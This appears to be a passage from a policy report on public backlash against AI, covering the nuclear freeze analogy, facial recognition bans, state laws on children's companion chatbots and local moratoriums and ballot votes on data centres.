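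Protest may also have influenced Gorbachev. He said in an American newspaper in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, and Wittner reports that he met Western campaigners often and followed their advice when he halted Soviet nuclear tests. Gorbachev had diplomatic reasons to praise the campaigners, but stopping the tests was a real concession. The freeze campaign was one of several influences on him, alongside European protesters, Western scientists and a weak Soviet economy.

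The evidence that the campaign changed Reagan's language is therefore strong. The campaign probably also hastened the 1982 talks, which began almost a year and a half after he took office. It is much harder to show that the United States would have refused the INF Treaty without the campaign.

The movement's clearest effects on weapons came through Congress. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) includes the fights over the MX missile and nuclear testing in the movement's record. Reagan wanted 100 MX missiles, but in 1985 Congress capped the number at 50. In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on nuclear tests, which later presidents extended for more than three decades. Both decisions also had other causes, including the end of the Cold War and doubts about where to base the MX.

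Wittner goes further and concludes that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. This overstates the campaign's success, since the United States was still putting new Trident II missiles on submarines. The country had stopped making warheads, but largely because the government had shut down the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado over safety and environmental violations.

The treaties were less durable than the test moratorium. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

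### The dispute over the AI analogy

In *Freeze AI!*, an article in *The Nation*, Lovely (2026) argues that people who want to stop AI companies from replacing human workers can learn from the freeze campaign. Lovely attributes the campaign's success to its simple, ambitious and mutual demand, and to a broad coalition that included pacifists, labour unions and retired admirals. Lovely also cites the historian Henry Maar, who considers religious groups the movement's most important supporters.

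Irreplaceable, which organised a national walkout against AI in October 2026, made a bolder claim in *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". But relations got worse for more than a year after the march, and the two countries did not sign the INF Treaty until 1987.

In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (*National Review*), Rothman (2026) sees dogmatism in the choice of the freeze movement as a model. Rothman quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Defenders of the arms build-up thought a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages and leave Soviet leaders no reason to negotiate reductions.

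Lovely and Rothman are largely arguing about different things. The referendums support Lovely's view that a simple demand applying to both sides can win over a divided public. They aren't evidence against Krauthammer's objection that the policy itself was bad. The SS-20s are evidence for that objection, but a freeze would also have prevented later weapons on both sides, and nobody can say whether reductions would have followed. How much of this applies to AI depends on whether a halt could be verified, who would have to agree to it and who would pay for it.

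Verification looks harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, though perhaps not impossible. Satellites can find a large data centre much as they found missile silos, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on developing the most capable models can be verified and independently audited. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear experience to warn that definitions are difficult and critical. Inspectors can count new missiles, but negotiators on AI would have to decide whether improving an existing model amounts to building a new one.

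The nuclear record also suggests that political will matters as much as technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins a set of warnings for AI with the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept three, so they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests. Under the later INF Treaty, each country let the other station inspectors outside one of its missile plants for 13 years.

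The number of AI companies is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Many firms built nuclear weapons too, but a freeze did not require their consent because each government could stop its own contractors. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so two governments could in principle restrain most of them. But neither is likely to act alone. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why a one-sided slowdown would fail.

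A bigger problem may be that the two countries are not equally advanced in AI. Forsberg could propose that the United States and the Soviet Union stop where they were because their arsenals were roughly equal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. A freeze that starts while China is behind would keep it there, unless the leading country offered something in return.

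AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who pays for it. Contractors and their workers profited from missiles, but taxpayers paid for them, so a freeze promised to save public money. Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)* records that voters there also endorsed using the savings for tax cuts and human services. A halt to AI would instead cost companies revenue and could deprive customers of better products. Some workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might gain from a halt, which gives them a more personal stake than most freeze supporters had.

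Opponents of AI development also lack the control over funding that opponents of the MX missile used. The Pentagon had to ask Congress for money every year, and the missile programme shrank when a majority refused to fund it fully. AI companies get most of their development money from investors and customers, so to stop them, opponents would need Congress to pass a new law and either the president to sign it or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

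## Facial recognition bans and limits on chatbots for children

Opponents of a particular use of AI have often needed to persuade only a city council or a worried company to restrict it, whereas stopping AI development in general would take a national law. In the United States, they have won restrictions on police use of facial recognition since 2019 and on companion chatbots for children since 2025. These restrictions do not stop anyone from developing the underlying technology. Several places have since loosened their limits on facial recognition, while limits on chatbots are still spreading.

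### Error rates and the first city bans

To identify a suspect, police software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the ones for stored faces, often from mugshots or driving licences. It then lists the closest matches, which officers are supposed to treat as leads, not proof.

The best-known evidence against facial recognition came from a study of a related task, classifying faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three commercial programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of 189 face-matching algorithms. Many of them wrongly matched two different Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times as often as two white people,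 although the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps.

Even rare errors matter when a database is large. If an algorithm wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people, a search of ten million faces will produce about ten false matches. For a group with ten times that error rate, the number could reach 100.

In May 2019, seven months before NIST published its results, San Francisco became the first city to ban facial recognition when its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop city departments from using it. Pi and colleagues describe how a coalition of 26 local organisations cited the history of surveillance as well as error rates, including the FBI's infiltration of protest groups and the monitoring of Muslims after 2001. Some critics had wanted a moratorium instead. The police said they were not using the technology at the time, so the ban had little effect on them.

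Oakland and Berkeley in California and Somerville in Massachusetts passed bans later that year. Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, followed, and by the end of 2021 roughly twenty American jurisdictions had one. Most bans applied only to local government, but Portland also barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

Campaigners won the early bans before any wrongful arrest based on facial recognition was publicly known. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours. His case became public only that June. By early 2025 journalists had documented at least eight wrongful arrests that followed false matches, most of them of Black people. One of those arrested was a Detroit woman who was eight months pregnant. The city's police chief blamed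 "poor investigative work" rather than the software.

The arrests led to rules narrower than the bans. Detroit's police still use facial recognition, but when the city settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that they would not arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up.

### The corporate sales halts of June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and huge protests against police racism followed across the country. Within three weeks of the murder, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all announced limits on selling facial recognition, although the technology had played no part in the killing.

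| Company | What it announced | Stated duration | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | An end to its general-purpose facial recognition products | Permanent | In 2023 it won a British government contract that included face matching |
| Amazon | No police use of face matching in its Rekognition software | One year | In 2021 it extended the halt until further notice |
| Microsoft | No sales of facial recognition to US police | Until a federal law regulates it | Congress passed no such law, and in 2024 Microsoft applied a similar ban to an AI cloud service |

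Amazon's temporary halt lasted longer than originally planned. IBM's permanent exit was not complete, but the company said the British system was consistent with its promise because it would not carry out mass surveillance.

The halts probably changed little for police departments, because none of the three companies was a leading supplier to them. Specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which depended on this business, kept selling. Unlike the European supermarkets that dropped GM ingredients, the three companies gave up only a small line of business.

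### Reversals in Virginia, New Orleans and elsewhere

In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. Police objected, and in 2022 the legislature let them use it for a list of purposes, provided that NIST had found the algorithm at least 98 per cent accurate, with minimal differences between demographic groups.

The accuracy condition addressed much of opponents' argument about error rates, since the best algorithms had improved quickly. But the 98 per cent refers to how often the software finds the right person, not how often it picks out the wrong one. NIST's tests also cannot measure how carefully an officer will check a match from a blurred security video.

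New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising sharply, the city council voted 4 to 2 to let police use it when investigating violent crimes. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that officers had exceeded that limit for two years by receiving live alerts from a private camera network that scanned the faces of passers-by.

San Francisco voters passed Proposition E in March 2024, which lets police adopt new surveillance tools and seek approval afterward, within a year. A lawsuit the same year alleged that officers had evaded the city's facial recognition ban by getting civilians to run searches for them. New York's police department had barred its officers from using Clearview AI, but in June 2024 a fire marshal ran a Clearview search for the police to identify a suspect from a protest at Columbia University. A judge dismissed the resulting case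 a year later, citing misconduct in the surveillance.

California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras lapsed in January 2023. Other bans survived, including those in Boston and Portland.

### The EU's rule and police use in 2026

The European Parliament voted in 2023 to ban live facial recognition in public places outright, but national governments insisted on exceptions for the police. The resulting rule in the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits police from using live biometric identification in public except for three purposes:

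- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police need approval from a court or independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. A country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, so the ban remains total in countries that don't. The Act allows police to search recorded footage under looser conditions. It also bans companies from building databases by indiscriminately copying face images from the internet, as Clearview AI did.

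Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, which it has largely avoided paying. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group Noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview's executives. Canada had more success in 2020, when Clearview withdrew from the country during an investigation by privacy regulators.

No US federal law specifically limits police use of facial recognition, but fifteen states had some limits by the end of 2024, such as requiring a warrant or allowing searches only for serious crimes. Federal immigration agents began using a phone app in 2025 to identify people by their faces. The British government, which is not bound by the EU's law, announced in January 2026 that it would increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition from ten to fifty. Police use has therefore grown overall,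 despite the local bans.

### Deaths, lawsuits and Character.AI's decision

The campaign to limit chatbots for children began with individual deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. More families sued in December, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' outputs were protected speech, not a product, but in 2025 a federal judge let much of Garcia's case go ahead.

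In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They and Garcia then testified before a Senate committee. Other parents have come forward since. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl, Juliana, who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

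State attorneys general could act without a new law because they already enforce consumer protection rules. In August 2025, 44 of them sent AI companies a joint letter warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. The next month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told OpenAI he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's effect on young users, and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into several companies, according to AM 920 The Answer's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

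On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November, though they could still use other features, such as creating stories. The company said fewer than 10 per cent of its users had given an age under 18, so the change affected only a small part of its audience. Children can lie about their age, so the actual share was probably higher and the limit is easier to evade.

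In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case, and Kentucky became the first state to sue the company. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Part of Florida's suit concerns an adult gunman who allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice before a shooting at Florida State University (Tulfo and Liu, 2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*).

### What the chatbot laws require

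Most of the new state laws regulate how chatbots behave but still let children use them. The table covers five state laws and the two main federal proposals.

| Law or bill | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Tell users they are talking to AI, and offer crisis resources to those who express a wish to harm themselves | In force since November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure and suicide-prevention measures for all users; limits on sexual content and reminders to take breaks for minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
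| Washington HB 2225 | Disclosure, repeated in long conversations; crisis protocols; limits on sexual content for minors | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Disclosure, crisis protocols and break reminders for minors | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Disclosure and safety protocols | Takes effect 1 July 2027 |
| GUARD Act (federal) | No AI companions for minors; age verification; criminal penalties for some sexual content | Passed a Senate committee in April 2026 |
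| House child safety package (federal) | Includes a ban on chatbots claiming to be licensed professionals | Passed the House in June 2026 |

By June 2026, eleven states had passed chatbot laws, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). They included conservative states such as Idaho and Nebraska, where the legislature approved the law 49 to 0. The laws are also becoming broader. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that Oregon and Washington regulate both disclosure and design features that keep users talking. The California, Oregon and Washington laws all let people sue companies directly, so enforcement does not depend on an attorney general having the time and money for a case.

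Both chambers of Congress want to protect children from chatbots but have disagreed on how. The GUARD Act passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 22 to 0 but was still waiting for a full Senate vote in June. The House passed its own package 267 to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out a "duty of care", a general obligation to protect young users from harm, which senators considered essential. A Senate committee later advanced four rival proposals, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* quoted senators who called the House package "toothless".

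### How industry shaped the laws

The technology industry fought hard over the strongest bills. In California, AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Newsday reported a proposed penalty of $25,000 per violation. The state senate had already narrowed the bill considerably (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025).

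Several industry groups first opposed both AB 1064 and SB 243, then backed SB 243 as the alternative after winning concessions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. On 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, saying that it might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots. Sixteen days later, the threat of lawsuits and stricter laws led Character.AI to go further than SB 243 required and announce that it would bar minors from open-ended chat.

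Companies have tried to influence bills from the drafting stage. McQue reports that Google helped draft state chatbot bills while seeking exemptions for some of its products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found similar wording in bills from six states. In Hawaii's version, some duties applied only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Safety advocates called this a loophole because a company that suspected a user was a child could still avoid those duties.

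In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that lawmakers are copying ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification, and should rely more on parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Congress that the GUARD Act defined chatbots so broadly that it could cut children off from AI tutors. Age checks also require adults to prove their age, which reduces privacy for people the law is not meant to restrict.

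### Why police resisted more successfully

Both campaigns could point to harm that had already happened, but only in the facial recognition debate could the other side also point to victims. Police could cite murders and assaults that a match had helped solve, and this argument became more persuasive when crime rose. Some teenagers value companion chatbots, and one in three of those surveyed by Common Sense Media said they had used them for social interaction or emotional support. But few teenagers lobby legislators, and companies can hardly defend sexual conversations with children as a benefit.

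Chatbot campaigners also asked for less than opponents of facial recognition had. San Francisco's facial recognition ban covered every use by city departments, including searches for missing children. For adults' conversations, most chatbot laws require only disclosure and crisis measures, and companies can comply by changing their software. When campaigners asked for something closer to a ban, as with AB 1064, they met much stronger resistance.

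Both companies gave up little, but the effects differed. When IBM gave up facial recognition, police departments that bought the software elsewhere could keep using it. Character.AI ran the service that the families were suing over, so its decision directly changed what its users could do. Children can still move to other chatbots, which is one reason campaigners want laws that cover every company.

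Police are also permanently involved in local politics and can return to a council each year with new crime figures, whereas a volunteer coalition has to reassemble each time. AI companies have far more money than police associations, and by one advocacy group's count, tech companies spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against California's AI bills in 2025. But on child safety, AI companies have mostly tried to weaken rules rather than block them, probably because few legislators want to oppose bereaved parents in public.

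The chatbot laws are too new to compare fairly with the facial recognition bans on how long they last. Virginia reversed its facial recognition rule after one year and New Orleans after less than two, while most chatbot laws have not yet taken effect. Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's chatbot law, already worries that a weaker federal law could override it.

### Outcomes in 43 disputes over AI

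*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* allows a wider comparison. Pi and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", which returned 296 results, and added cases from two earlier studies and the press. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. From these they selected 43 disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, stopping when further cases revealed no new patterns.

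In 16 of the 43 disputes, the organisation abandoned the system or practice, at least in part. Fifteen disputes, including five of those 16, led to changes in policy or institutions. In total, 26 disputes, or 60 per cent, had at least one of these outcomes. Six produced only a symbolic response or none. Most of the rest were unresolved or led to technical fixes. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so the 60 per cent is not a success rate for AI protest in general.

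Outcomes in the study's cases also differed between the two technologies. Only three of the seven facial recognition cases led to a withdrawal or reform: Clearview's exit from Canada, San Francisco's ban and the changes in Detroit. A judge suspended facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022, but a higher court let it resume that October on grounds of public security. A campaign against police cameras in Hyderabad, India, achieved no clear change.

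All four disputes over harmful or misleading chatbots led to changes in the product. Air Canada compensated a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and updated the system. The US National Eating Disorders Association shut down a chatbot in 2023 after it gave weight-loss tips to people seeking help. In South Korea, Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee Luda in January 2021 after it produced hate speech. The fourth dispute involved Character.AI. Four disputes are too few to support a general rule, but in each of them users could show what the chatbot had said and who ran it.

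Pi and colleagues conclude that strength in one respect cannot make up for weakness in another. A large coalition achieves little if no authority can enforce its demand, and clear proof of harm may not be enough if the organisation has no workable alternative. They also find that proof of who caused the harm matters most early in a dispute, and that enforcement matters most after a victory. Even a withdrawal may be temporary, as with Lee Luda, which Scatter Lab released in a new version in 2022 after publishing an ethics checklist.

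## Local and state limits on data centres

Data centres need land, and local authorities usually decide what gets built on it. By early November 2026, American towns and counties had more than 300 data-centre moratoriums in force. Opposition to data centres has produced more binding limits than any other backlash against AI.

The federal government has little say over data centre projects. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, explains that they typically need no federal permit. On 3 December President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permitting for infrastructure. The law will affect power plants and, to some extent, data centres, but states and localities will still make most of the decisions.

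### Land, power, water and permits

Landowners may build only what the zoning code allows in their district, and many codes were written before large data centres existed. The City of St. Louis found that its code treated data centres as offices or warehouses, which can let a developer build without a special vote. Opponents therefore press councils to name data centres in the code and either exclude them or require case-by-case approval. When a developer needs land rezoned, the council has to vote anyway, and residents can attend in large numbers.

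Power is harder to find than land. Meta's planned data centre in Piqua, Ohio, could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, which is more power than a million American homes use on average. A utility has to agree to supply that much, and may first have to build lines and substations. Kansas City now asks developers for letters from utilities confirming they have enough capacity, according to the public radio station KCUR (2026). A utility that won't sign can therefore hold up a project. Developers who generate their own power with gas turbines need air permits instead.

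Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Evaporating water removes this heat cheaply, while closed cooling systems use far less water but usually more electricity. A developer who needs water must get it from a city or drill for it, and opponents can contest either source. In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged the state's approval of wells for the project, arguing that officials had skipped the public notice required by state law (Levy 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*). Opponents of nuclear plants used similar procedural arguments in the 1970s.

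Many developers also want tax breaks or help with financing, which need council approval. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, such tax incentives now need approval from voters.

### What the counts measure

The best-known count of affected projects comes from Data Center Watch, run by the AI security company 10a Labs. According to its *Q1 2026* report, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch also counted 833 opposition groups across 49 states, more than double the number a quarter earlier.

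The $130 billion figure, like the global figure for contested energy projects, includes delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, so it overstates what opponents stopped. In Data Center Watch's first report, which covered May 2024 to March 2025, opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. If the ratio was the same in 2026, they blocked about $37 billion of that year's total. Some of the blocked projects might never have been built anyway, because developers often apply in several places for each data centre they intend to build. When one Ohio utility began requiring long financial commitments in 2025, requests for power fell from 30 gigawatts to 13.

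Counts of moratoriums also differ. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026), an Axios article, includes a chart showing 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 a year earlier, based on a survey by the legal researcher Michael Bommarito. Hunter reports that a laboratory affiliated with the University of Virginia reviewed only 73 for the same June, then 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. No government keeps a register, so researchers must find these votes in council records and local news, and they may treat extensions or minor measures differently. Both counts show a very steep rise, though the laboratory's figures also suggest that the pace had slowed by autumn.

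Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the moratoriums have held up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity. Its count of three projects is compatible with Data Center Watch's 75 because Data Center Watch counts every kind of local opposition. A moratorium usually stops only new applications, and many of the councils that passed one probably had none to stop. Some moratoriums may also have deterred developers from applying, which neither count would record.

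Moratoriums most often last one year, so many of those adopted in the summer of 2026 will lapse in the summer of 2027 unless councils extend them. Councils usually say they need the time to write rules on zoning, water and energy. Once adopted, those rules replace the temporary ban with conditions on building. St. Louis followed a similar process. In September 2025 its mayor restricted where data centres could go, and in February 2026 planners published a proposed zoning framework.

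### How Piqua voters removed their commissioners

In November 2025 the city commission of Piqua, a city of about 20,000 people in western Ohio, used an emergency resolution to approve a $1 billion data centre on about 600 acres, along with a tax abatement. Ohio cities use emergency measures to make decisions take effect immediately, which usually rules out a referendum. The city had also signed a non-disclosure agreement with the developer, J5 LLC, so residents did not know which company they were dealing with.

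More than 2,500 people signed an online petition, and about two dozen protested outside a commission meeting in the spring. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* traced J5 to Meta through a Nevada corporate filing, which listed a building at Meta's headquarters as J5's address and a Facebook lawyer as its manager. Hunterbrook's affiliated investment firm held no positions related to the article.

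The city of Piqua, Ohio, confirmed Meta's involvement only in August 2026, when it announced that the company had pledged $8 million for fire trucks, police cars and other emergency equipment. The city commission also approved an agreement with the utility AES Ohio to supply the data centre. The vice mayor, Frank DeBrosse, told the meeting that Piqua had long "yearned for someone to take a chance on us". According to WHIO, a local television station, the leader of Save Piqua, the main opposition group, called it insulting to present the money as a gift, since it would cover risks that Meta was creating.

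Opponents of data centres in Piqua tried to change the city's charter and replace three of its commissioners, including the mayor, because undoing the approvals one by one would have been slow. The county arranged a special election in which residents could recall the three and choose their successors. On 3 November, residents recalled all three and voted to prohibit data centres (Ali, 2026, *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*).

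The vote did not by itself cancel Meta's project. Ohio courts generally judge a building application by the rules in force when the developer filed it, so a later ban may not apply to a project that already has approval. In nearby Urbana, the developer Thor submitted a site plan before the council adopted a 12-month pause. Thor sued to have the plan considered, saying it had already spent more than $19 million, according to WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute* (2026). Urbana's voters have since approved a ban. *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger* (Shakur, 2026) reported that two days after the election, it was unclear whether a new limit in Trenton, another Ohio city, would cover a data centre that the property company Prologis is developing there.

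Opponents in Peculiar, Missouri, had an easier task in 2024 because they acted before the developer had permits. Diode Ventures wanted to build up to seven data-centre buildings there for $1.5 billion, and the town had already added data centres to the uses allowed in its light industrial zone. A Facebook group against the project grew to nearly 1,000 members, equal to about a sixth of the town's population, KSHB reported. The planning commission split 3 to 3. The elected aldermen then voted unanimously to remove data centres from the allowed uses, which meant Diode could not build. Some aldermen said city staff had misled them (Bassett, in *Peculiar unanimously kills data center*).

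Secrecy can deprive residents of this early chance. In Middleton Township, Ohio, residents had 30 days to demand a referendum on a zoning change. BG Independent News reported that non-disclosure agreements hid Meta's name until after construction had begun, long after the deadline. Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy. One supporter of a different Ohio project argued in WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026) that announcing a site a year early would let a competitor buy land nearby and build faster. But residents who discover a deal late tend to get angry at the officials who signed it. An Ohio legislator has proposed banning village, township and county boards from signing non-disclosure agreements, and by December some residents of Union, near Dayton, wanted to recall their city leaders over a data-centre plan.

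### The 2026 ballot measures

News reports commonly quote two totals for votes on data centres, both published by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) covers only 3 November, when 40 of 41 results went against data centres. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) adds six votes from earlier in the year, all of which also favoured limits, for a total of 46 out of 47. In one of the six, held in June, voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, approved California's first permanent ban on data centres.

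The 40 results against data centres on 3 November included both restrictions that passed and permissions that failed.

| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, such as one on large data centres only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval for certain projects | 2 | Passed |
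| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax incentives | 1 | Passed |
| Advisory statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Advisory statement of support | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning or permission for a particular site | 5 | Failed |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Failed |

Nine of the 40 were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, partly because its constitution lets residents amend city charters by petition. Trenton's council tried to keep a ban off the ballot by demanding 820 signatures. Residents had 336 and argued the state constitution required only 128. The Ohio Supreme Court agreed that the council had disregarded the law and ordered a vote, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*.

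Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Its voters rejected, by 325 votes to 105, a proposal for independent reviews and public hearings on large developments of any kind, not just data centres. The proposal would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital already had permission to build there. The mayor objected to the result being described as a referendum on data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). A tracker by the polling firm Redbud Consulting includes only measures whose question is specifically about data centres, so it might leave Harwood out.

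These results come from places where opponents were already organised enough to get a measure on the ballot, or where a council expected trouble, so they don't show that 98 per cent of towns would vote the same way. Polls of wider populations also find large majorities. Trapnell notes that 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction in October. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* cites a Wisconsin poll in which 69 per cent thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits, including 62 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats. In a national exit poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose a data centre in their community.

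On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Under such bonds, a city typically holds title to the property and leases it to the company, which repays the bonds and makes negotiated payments in place of property tax. Because the vote was on this arrangement rather than on whether to allow construction, it is weaker evidence of local enthusiasm than a vote before construction would have been. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a vote on a moratorium for 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote on a ban the same month.

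### State moratoriums and permit halts

State legislatures have considered many more data-centre bills than they have passed. Members filed over 300 in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found that by June, states were struggling to pass restrictions while towns were succeeding. State legislators have to consider unions, utilities and counties that want the investment, while town councils hear mainly from the people who would live next to a data centre.

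Maine came closest to imposing a statewide moratorium. In April its legislature passed LD 307, which would have halted new data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because the bill made no exception for a project with strong local support at a closed paper mill in Jay. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, reports that communities across the country then turned to ballot measures to regulate data centres.

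In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order that paused environmental permits for larger data centres. By the end of October, the order had delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Other states were slow to follow. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) described governors and legislators elsewhere as hesitant in August, even though most states by then had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

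Texas mattered more because developers were building some of the world's largest data centres there. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican seeking re-election, ordered an audit of projects seeking to connect to the state's electricity grid, which added months to their schedules. On 21 September he told the state environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits. Construction continued at some very large sites, including Stargate Frontier (1.8 gigawatts) and Nexus Hubbard (6.4 gigawatts, mostly meant for Anthropic) (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

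Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a moratorium that would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. She takes office in January 2027. The legislature's regular session ends by the middle of that year, and the next one does not begin until 2029. Republicans kept the state senate and could block those laws, but doing so might prolong the moratorium. California's 1976 halt on new reactors has lasted for decades because the condition for lifting it has not been met. But a governor's moratorium is much easier to reverse than a statute, and Hinojosa will at first have to work with environmental commissioners whom Abbott appointed.

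The group Conserve Ohio wants voters to amend the state constitution to prohibit data centres with a peak load above 25 megawatts, which would rule out most modern ones. It missed the deadline for the 2026 ballot and is aiming for 2027, according to Henry, in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*. If the amendment passes, developers could no longer get around one town's ban by building large data centres elsewhere in Ohio.

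### Why residents object

Signers of the Piqua petition cited water, tranquillity and financial stability, and said they were "not against progress". Local campaigns elsewhere raise similar concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had campaigned on these issues for years. Near Memphis, environmental groups criticised Elon Musk's xAI for running as many as 35 gas turbines for months without air permits. In rural areas, opposition to data centres has united conservative farmers who worry about land and wells with environmental groups on the left.

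Noise is a reasonable complaint against data centres. Cooling fans run day and night, and backup generators need regular testing. Most noise rules use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low frequencies, so a constant hum can comply with the limit and still keep neighbours awake. Distance and sound barriers reduce the noise, so a council can often solve the problem with conditions instead of a ban.

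It is unclear how much of the opposition is about AI itself. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Ohio already has more than 200 data centres, most of which opened with little protest, which could mean that AI has changed how people see them. But the new ones are also far larger, and people can object to a 600-acre site next to their homes without having an opinion about AI. Dislike of AI and of large technology companies probably makes opponents easier to recruit, while concerns about bills, water and noise give them arguments that a zoning board can act on.

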